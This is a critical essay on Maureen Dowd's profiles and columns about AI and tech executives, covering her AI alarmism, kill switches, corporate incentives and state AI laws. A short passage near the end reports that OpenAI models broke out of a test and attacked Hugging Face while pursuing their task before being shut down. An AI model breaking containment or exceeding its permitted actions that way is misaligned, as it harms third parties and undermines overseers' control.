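Clancy (2017) recommended the article to *Fortune*'s readers within days, in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*. She thought Dowd had done "a masterful job" of showing where prominent AI enthusiasts stood on the ethics of the technology. But she had a reservation about Musk, writing, "Methinks Musk doth protest too much." She pointed out that Tesla's self-driving cars and SpaceX's rockets both depended on machine learning.

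This is weak evidence that Musk was insincere, since someone can sell self-driving cars and still fear a machine that outthinks everyone. Clancy had better reason to suspect that he might be playing to an audience, because the warnings brought him attention whether he meant them or not. She decided that it hardly mattered, since he was making people think about the subject. It matters more for a profile, because readers want to know what he believes.

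The warmest praise came eight years later from Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral, who read the piece in Dowd's 2025 collection and called it the best essay explaining AI that he had seen. He found it deeply researched and frightening. O'Dowd is a great admirer of hers, and he praises her access and honesty but doesn't name anything about AI that she explains better than other writers. His verdict is best taken as that of a general reader, the kind she says she had in mind.

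Dowd had written for *Vanity Fair* before. Salon's *The sexing up of Tina Fey* (2008) discusses her cover story on Fey, the comedian who had been impersonating Sarah Palin, that year's Republican vice-presidential nominee. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Dowd's Fey Profile* (2008) notes that she drank vodka martinis with Fey's husband at the couple's apartment for the story, and suggests that she saw a kindred spirit in Fey.

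### Thiel, Musk again and Karp

In January 2017, shortly before the *Vanity Fair* article came out, the *Times* ran Dowd's interview with Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook who had given $1.25 million to support Trump and joined his transition team. They met over wine at the Monkey Bar in Manhattan. The Irish Times' reprint, *Inside the mind of Peter Thiel, Donald Trump’s tech bestie*, quotes Thiel as saying the more likely danger is that Trump will change "way too little". Dowd asked whether he had needed to pressure "anti-Trump tech titans" such as Musk to attend a meeting at Trump Tower. He said everyone was at first afraid of being the only one there, but by the end they were afraid of being the only one to miss it.

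Her questions were often pointed. She asked whether Palantir, the data-mining company Thiel had co-founded, would help the new administration build a registry of Muslims. "We would not do that," he said, and the article turns next to his book. When she raised the danger of a presidential tweet starting a war with North Korea, he replied that a Twitter war was not a real one. The original also had a "Confirm or Deny" section, the quick-fire round that ends many of her interviews. The Advocate quotes Thiel as saying in that section that he would be fine with California leaving the United States, and that its leaving would help Trump get re-elected.

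Dowd interviewed Musk again by telephone in July 2020. Much of the interview, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, is about his girlfriend, the singer Grimes, their new baby and his plan to sell his houses. But OpenAI had just released GPT-3, its latest language model, and Musk said it had made Grimes "quite concerned" about AI. He told Dowd that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, which meant by mid-2025, and that clever people overlooked this because they could not imagine a computer as clever as themselves. In autumn 2025 even Yudkowsky was still calling the models then in use "small, cute hatchling dragons". Musk's prediction was therefore too early, though he was much closer than those who thought it could never happen.

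In August 2024 Dowd profiled Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. Ma (2024) reported his remark to the *Times* that the United States would "very likely" face a war on three fronts, against China, Russia and Iran. The NonZero Newsletter called the profile "long and favorable" and treated it as part of Karp's growing prominence, along with an appearance on Bill Maher's television show. Favourable coverage is valuable to a company that sells targeting software to the Pentagon, and the problem of access that came up over Amy Pascal in 2014 applies here with higher stakes.

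### *Notorious*

Harper published *Notorious: Portraits of Stars from Hollywood, Culture, Fashion, and Tech* in March 2025. Its 32 subjects include Musk and Thiel, and range from Paul Newman, whom Dowd profiled in 1986, to people she interviewed in 2024. Leiter, who reviewed the book for the website Theater Pizzazz, describes it as a collection of her *Times* essays, but it also includes her work for *Vanity Fair*. Dowd told Purdum that she was proudest of the AI piece in the book.

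Leiter thought the AI chapter "excellently done" and was unsettled by how casually Musk talked about existential threats. He also liked Dowd's "light hand" with Thiel, which let readers judge Thiel for themselves. His main complaint was that the book has no index.

Kirkus Reviews' *Notorious* (2025) was less favorable about the same restraint. Its reviewer wrote that Dowd mostly "does not directly challenge her sources", and found less depth than in Lillian Ross's *Picture*, a classic account of the making of a film. The reviewer credited her with getting people past their talking points, and ended by calling the book "a guilty pleasure, yet a pleasure nonetheless". The publisher's listing, NetGalley's *Notorious* (2025), shortens this to "A pleasure."

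Dowd says she chose people she really wanted to explore, including some whose talent or leadership she admired and some she had a crush on. That explains her gentleness toward them, although Kevin Costner, one of the crushes, comes across badly in his own quotes. She also let Peter Thiel talk, which put a prediction on the record that readers could check later. He told her that even after a series of conservative appointments, the Supreme Court might never overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. The court overturned it in 2022.

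## What she argues about AI, and how well it holds

Since 2023, Dowd has developed one argument about AI in a series of columns. She argues that AI will become more capable than people, and that the men building it will not hold it back because money and ego drive them. She expects no restraint from politicians either, because some want the men's money and most do not understand the technology. She concludes that the public should be alarmed. She reports a good deal about the executives and politicians, but for her claims about what AI itself will do, she mostly relies on other people's authority and sometimes cites none.

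### ChatGPT, Hollywood and the firing of Altman

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dowd tried it and decided that it was "typing, not writing", because the creative spark requires humanity. In the next sentence she warned that AI could soon be sentient. She did not argue for either claim, and her case does not need sentience, because a system without feelings could still outmanoeuvre people.

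She was also unclear that year about the kill switch. In January she wrote that technologists talked about kill switches but would never pull the plug once "their baby turns into M3gan", the murderous doll of a recent horror film. In May, in a column that The Irish Times reprinted, she wrote that they had "no interest in installing a kill switch". In December she wrote that nobody, even in Silicon Valley, "has any clue how to control it". Refusing to use a switch, refusing to build one and not knowing how to build one are different problems. A law can make a company install a safeguard only if someone has invented it. Dowd is interested in character, so she tends to focus on refusal, although Yudkowsky had told her in 2017 that he was still working out how to build a switch that would last.

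The May column was about the decline of the humanities. Leon Wieseltier, who edits the journal *Liberties*, asked Dowd whether society would trust "the engineers and the capitalists" to decide what is right and wrong. His concern is a good reason not to leave those decisions to engineers, but a weaker one for Dowd's proposed remedy, "an army of thoughtful English majors", who would still need someone to explain the technology to them. She acknowledged that AI had just discovered an antibiotic that kills a superbug, then joked, instead of making an argument, that it might eventually see people as superbugs.

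Her most practical AI column came in July 2023, during the Hollywood strikes. Picciano reproduces it in *Maureen Dowd on “Watch Out for the Fake Tom Cruise”*. Screenwriters wanted protection against replacement by algorithms, and actors wanted to keep control of their digital likenesses. Jaron Lanier, the sceptic of her 2014 column, told her that people should have a right to payment when their work trains an AI system. He thought the strikers might set legal precedents that would later protect drivers and people in auto body shops. Dowd identifies who was at risk and what would help them, and her argument does not depend on superintelligence.

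She wrote about an AI apocalypse again in December, after OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman and taken him back. She compared the company to the aliens in a *Twilight Zone* episode whose book, *To Serve Man*, turns out to be a cookbook. Picciano's *Maureen Dowd on “Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse”* repeats the *Times* headline, which was harder on Altman than anything in the column. In the text, she describes him as smooth, friendly with reporters and "less interested in peril than investors".

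The episode suited her method because a few people's quarrels had decided who would run the company. Dowd suggested that Altman might have provoked the revolt by reducing the role of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and she asked whether the board had seen an alarming advance in the technology. She acknowledged that nobody outside knew. But the boardroom quarrel would have looked much the same if the technology were harmless, so it is evidence only about how badly people govern AI companies.

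### Trump's new friends and a chatbot called Ani

In January 2025 Dowd brought her two subjects together in *Fast Times at West Wing High*, which describes technology executives competing for Donald Trump's attention after his return to office. Mark Zuckerberg had praised Trump and ended fact-checking at Meta. Altman appeared at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, a venture to spend $100 billion, and eventually $500 billion, on computing for AI. He posted the same week that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways". Elon Musk, who had an office in the West Wing, posted that the partners did not have the money. Trump said Musk had posted this because he hated "one of the people" involved.

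All of that is reporting, but Dowd then supplied a motive. She imagined the executives thinking that they could "reprogram the government's regulatory engine" to suit themselves, which at that point was a guess, though a reasonable one. Two weeks later, she wrote a column calling Trump and Musk two Emperors of Chaos. *Maureen Dowd on Trump and Musk* (Picciano, 2025) reproduces the column, which ends with Lanier's fantasy of an AI Trump who runs for a third term by arguing that he "isn't really the president".

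For her September 2025 column, Dowd tried the "companions" that Musk's company xAI had added to its chatbot, Grok. Ani, an anime figure in a corset, said things like "People think I'm 16", then assured the user that she was 22. She wore less the longer a user stayed. Valentine, the male version, took off his shirt on request. Dowd predicted that such chatbots would pull lonely young men further away from friendship and dating. She offered no evidence beyond her own trial, but the trial is still a valuable record of what the company was selling.

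The column moves awkwardly from Ani to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Ani works by exploiting human desire, while a superintelligence, in Dowd's words, "won't need to bother with human desires", so Ani is a poor small-scale example of the danger in the book. A better one, which Dowd repeats from Yudkowsky and Soares, is a model that asked for donations after someone connected it to X. It ended up with more than $51 million in cryptocurrency, after early help from the investor Marc Andreessen. The model had not escaped anyone's control, since people connected it and gave it the money, but the example does make it easier to believe that an AI system could pay people to do things.

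Yudkowsky and Soares want international treaties, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Dowd reported this and called stopping the industry "far-fetched", but didn't say whether she would support such a treaty. Then she wrote, in her own voice, "An Armageddon is coming. AI will turn on us, inadvertently or nonchalantly." Her prediction drops the "if" in their book's title. In 2023 she had written that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thought AI "could malevolently turn on us". Over two years she became more certain, though nothing in the later column justifies that certainty. She also became more accurate about the mechanism, since the argument she was summarising doesn't require malice.

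### The departures of February 2026

The following February, Dowd wrote that "these geniuses who were supposed to escort us into a better, safer future" had become "the biggest sellouts of all time". As evidence, she cited three people who had left AI companies.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the "world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises, and said he would study poetry. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because she no longer believed it would support work on the two outcomes she feared most: a technology that manipulates its users and one that benefits only people who can pay. Ryan Beiermeister lost her job at OpenAI after objecting to its plans for erotica. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Dowd gave both accounts.

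In the passages Dowd quotes, none of the three departing employees predicts that AI will escape human control. Sharma comes closest, but he was writing about several dangers at once, and Dowd read too much into his farewell when she treated a line of verse he quoted, about time's unfolding, as a forecast of "AI dominance". In May she also called him Anthropic's "head of AI safety", a grander title than she had given him in February. The departures are better evidence that employees distrusted their companies' priorities than that AI will escape control.

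Dowd cited *Wired*'s report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Trump in 2025, with another $25 million on its way to a group that opposes politicians who favour regulation. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* adds that Andreessen spent $5.5 million to help elect Trump and that, according to Bloomberg, his firm is the first that senior officials call about AI policy. These payments make Dowd's January 2025 guess about what the executives wanted from Washington look much more plausible.

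### Musk falls, Amodei rises

In December 2023 Dowd still credited Musk with having been "passionate in working against rogue AI", whatever people thought of his "recent unraveling", and wrote that he had lost sleep and friendships over it. She did not mention that he had founded xAI that year, or that the company had released Grok the month before. By September 2025 she was writing that he had once worried about AI without a kill switch but was now "racing ahead". In 2026 she wrote that he had cared about AI safety in 2017 but now cared about posting on race.

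Dowd may be right that he changed, but her evidence for what he did later is stronger than her evidence for what he believed earlier, which is largely what he and his friends told her. If the warnings were partly a performance, as Clancy had suspected in *Fortune*, he had fewer convictions to abandon. Musk also accused OpenAI of breaching its founding contract, and lost that case on May 18, 2026 (*After Elon Musk's court loss comes the long hot AI summer*, The San Juan Daily Star, 2026). The verdict was about a contract and does not settle whether OpenAI kept to the ideals its founders had described to Dowd.

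Her favourite AI executive is now Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In mid-February she called him "the most responsible tech executive" in acknowledging AI's power. Two weeks later, in *Real Despots Hijack Artificial Intelligence*, Dowd (2026) described him as "one of the few in Silicon Valley advocating for humanity". She drew on his January essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", whose title matched a metaphor she already used. She called AI a toddler in January 2023, said it was approaching puberty that December and called it "a teenager now" in February 2026.

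Hegseth and Amodei were fighting over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), both uses were arguably illegal already, so the phrase "any lawful purpose" should have excluded them. Presumably the two sides did not trust each other to interpret the law. The dispute raises Musk's old question about Marcus Aurelius and Caligula. Dowd quoted Amodei's warning that a government could use AI to list everyone who disagrees with it, even people who had never openly said so. This could happen even if AI stays under human control, and Dowd's case for worrying about it is stronger than her case for worrying about Armageddon.

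She included some criticism. She mentioned that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in capturing Venezuela's president, and she responded to the company's attempt to teach Claude right from wrong with "Good luck!" Others were more critical of Amodei. Fortune (2026) described his essay as sincere but also a "novella-length marketing message", because the safeguards it recommended were the ones that distinguished Anthropic from its competitors. Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) objected that Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs while his company kept building and selling the technology that would cause it.

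According to Diplomatic Courier's *It Will Feel Like Tuesday*, Anthropic also abandoned its defining safety commitment on February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum and four days before Dowd's column. Dowd praised Amodei for his candour and his resistance to Hegseth. He may deserve praise for both, but that would not show that his company is safe.

### The humanities again, and a sceptic

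In *What AI Kant do* (May 2026), Dowd returned to the subject of the humanities, which technology executives had begun to recommend. Daniela Amodei, another founder of Anthropic, said that studying them would be "more important than ever". Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, told Dowd that stand-up comedian would be the last job AI took. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, reported that computer science enrolment at the university had fallen for the first time in twenty years.

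Dowd also reported evidence against the executives' view: her academic friends saw departments closing, and a Texas study had ranked the liberal arts last for financial return. She ended by suspecting the executives of wishful thinking. That was wise, and her own reporting on Ani gave another reason for doubt, which she didn't use. If lonely people will settle for faked affection, employers may accept faked empathy too, and being human will then protect fewer jobs than the executives hope.

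Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of the people Dowd quoted praising hard reading. In September, he wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which denied the claim her alarm depends on. He wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, that they may be impossible, and that enlarging current language models will not be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to design better successors, which Newport dismissed as an old Silicon Valley story.

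Newport may be right that more inventions are needed, but he gave no reason in the essay to think they are far off, and no good reason to rule out superintelligence. Lanier's similar doubts, from 2014, have aged badly. Still, Dowd gives readers no good reason to treat disaster as certain.

An incident that summer bears on both. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were still trying to complete a task people had set them, in a way the researchers had not anticipated. This is close to what Dowd meant by "inadvertently". Fortune also reported that OpenAI was able to shut the models down, so the kill switch worked in this case. The hard part is whether one would work against a much more capable system, which can't be determined from this incident.

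### Greed, competition or belief

Newport agrees with Dowd that the companies are reckless. He thinks OpenAI removed restrictions from the models in that test because it was desperate to make progress on a hacking benchmark. However, he disagrees with her about the motive. He accepts that OpenAI's wish to sell shares may have played a part, but the more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he blames their belief that humanity's fate depends on winning the race. People who believe this would behave badly even if no money were at stake.

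Schneier and Sanders (2026) offer a third explanation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. People who feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI founded OpenAI and then Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives captured each company in turn. On this account, it matters little who the executives are, because even a chief executive with scruples has to keep investors and keep up with competitors.

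Dowd's own material supports them more than she seems to notice. Sharma left Anthropic, which is run by the executive Dowd most admires, and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". If an executive's good character were enough, that should have been evident there. Character still explains some things, such as the feud between Musk and Altman, but it is a poor guide to whether replacing one executive with another would make AI safer.

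Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, objects to this way of writing. She argues that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. Her example is Altman, and she may not have had Dowd in mind, but her criticism applies to a good part of Dowd's work. It applies less well where Dowd writes about political spending, since that spending is meant to prevent regulation.

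Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the related complaint that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Dowd has written about strikers' pay, sexualised chatbots and surveillance, so she has not ignored present harms, but she tends to end on the apocalypse, as if those harms were not serious enough by themselves.

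### Calls to slow down, and three state laws

Dowd was right when she wrote in September 2025 that Musk and Altman were racing ahead, but a year later both men and Amodei were backing calls to slow AI down. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect self-serving reasons but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training, although he opposes a general pause.

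These appeals count against Dowd's picture of men who simply do not want restraint. An executive interested only in money would be unlikely to ask the government to stop his work, unless he expected the rules to hurt his rivals more. Competition explains the appeals better, because a company that fears losing the race has reason to want everyone to slow down together. A narrower version of Dowd's charge still holds, because the executives keep building while they ask for limits, and Brockman's money went to a group that fights politicians who would impose them.

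Her account of government needs more correction. She wrote in 2025 that Congress had failed to regulate because most lawmakers were "completely befuddled by AI". Soares, who had just visited Capitol Hill, had given her two other reasons. Silicon Valley had put more than $200 million into political groups to defeat candidates who were not on its side, and sympathetic lawmakers were afraid of sounding "too doom-ery". Confusion does not explain why lawmakers who privately agree with Soares keep quiet.

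Dowd also mentioned, in parentheses, that Congress had "barely" roused itself to kill a proposal to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. That vote deserved more attention, because states have since regulated AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

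So government no longer stands by, though its restraints are modest. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or at most 0.2% of that revenue. The Trump administration, meanwhile, has worked against restraints. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts that on February 27, Trump and Hegseth acted on the threat to blacklist Anthropic, which had asked for limits on the military's use of its AI.
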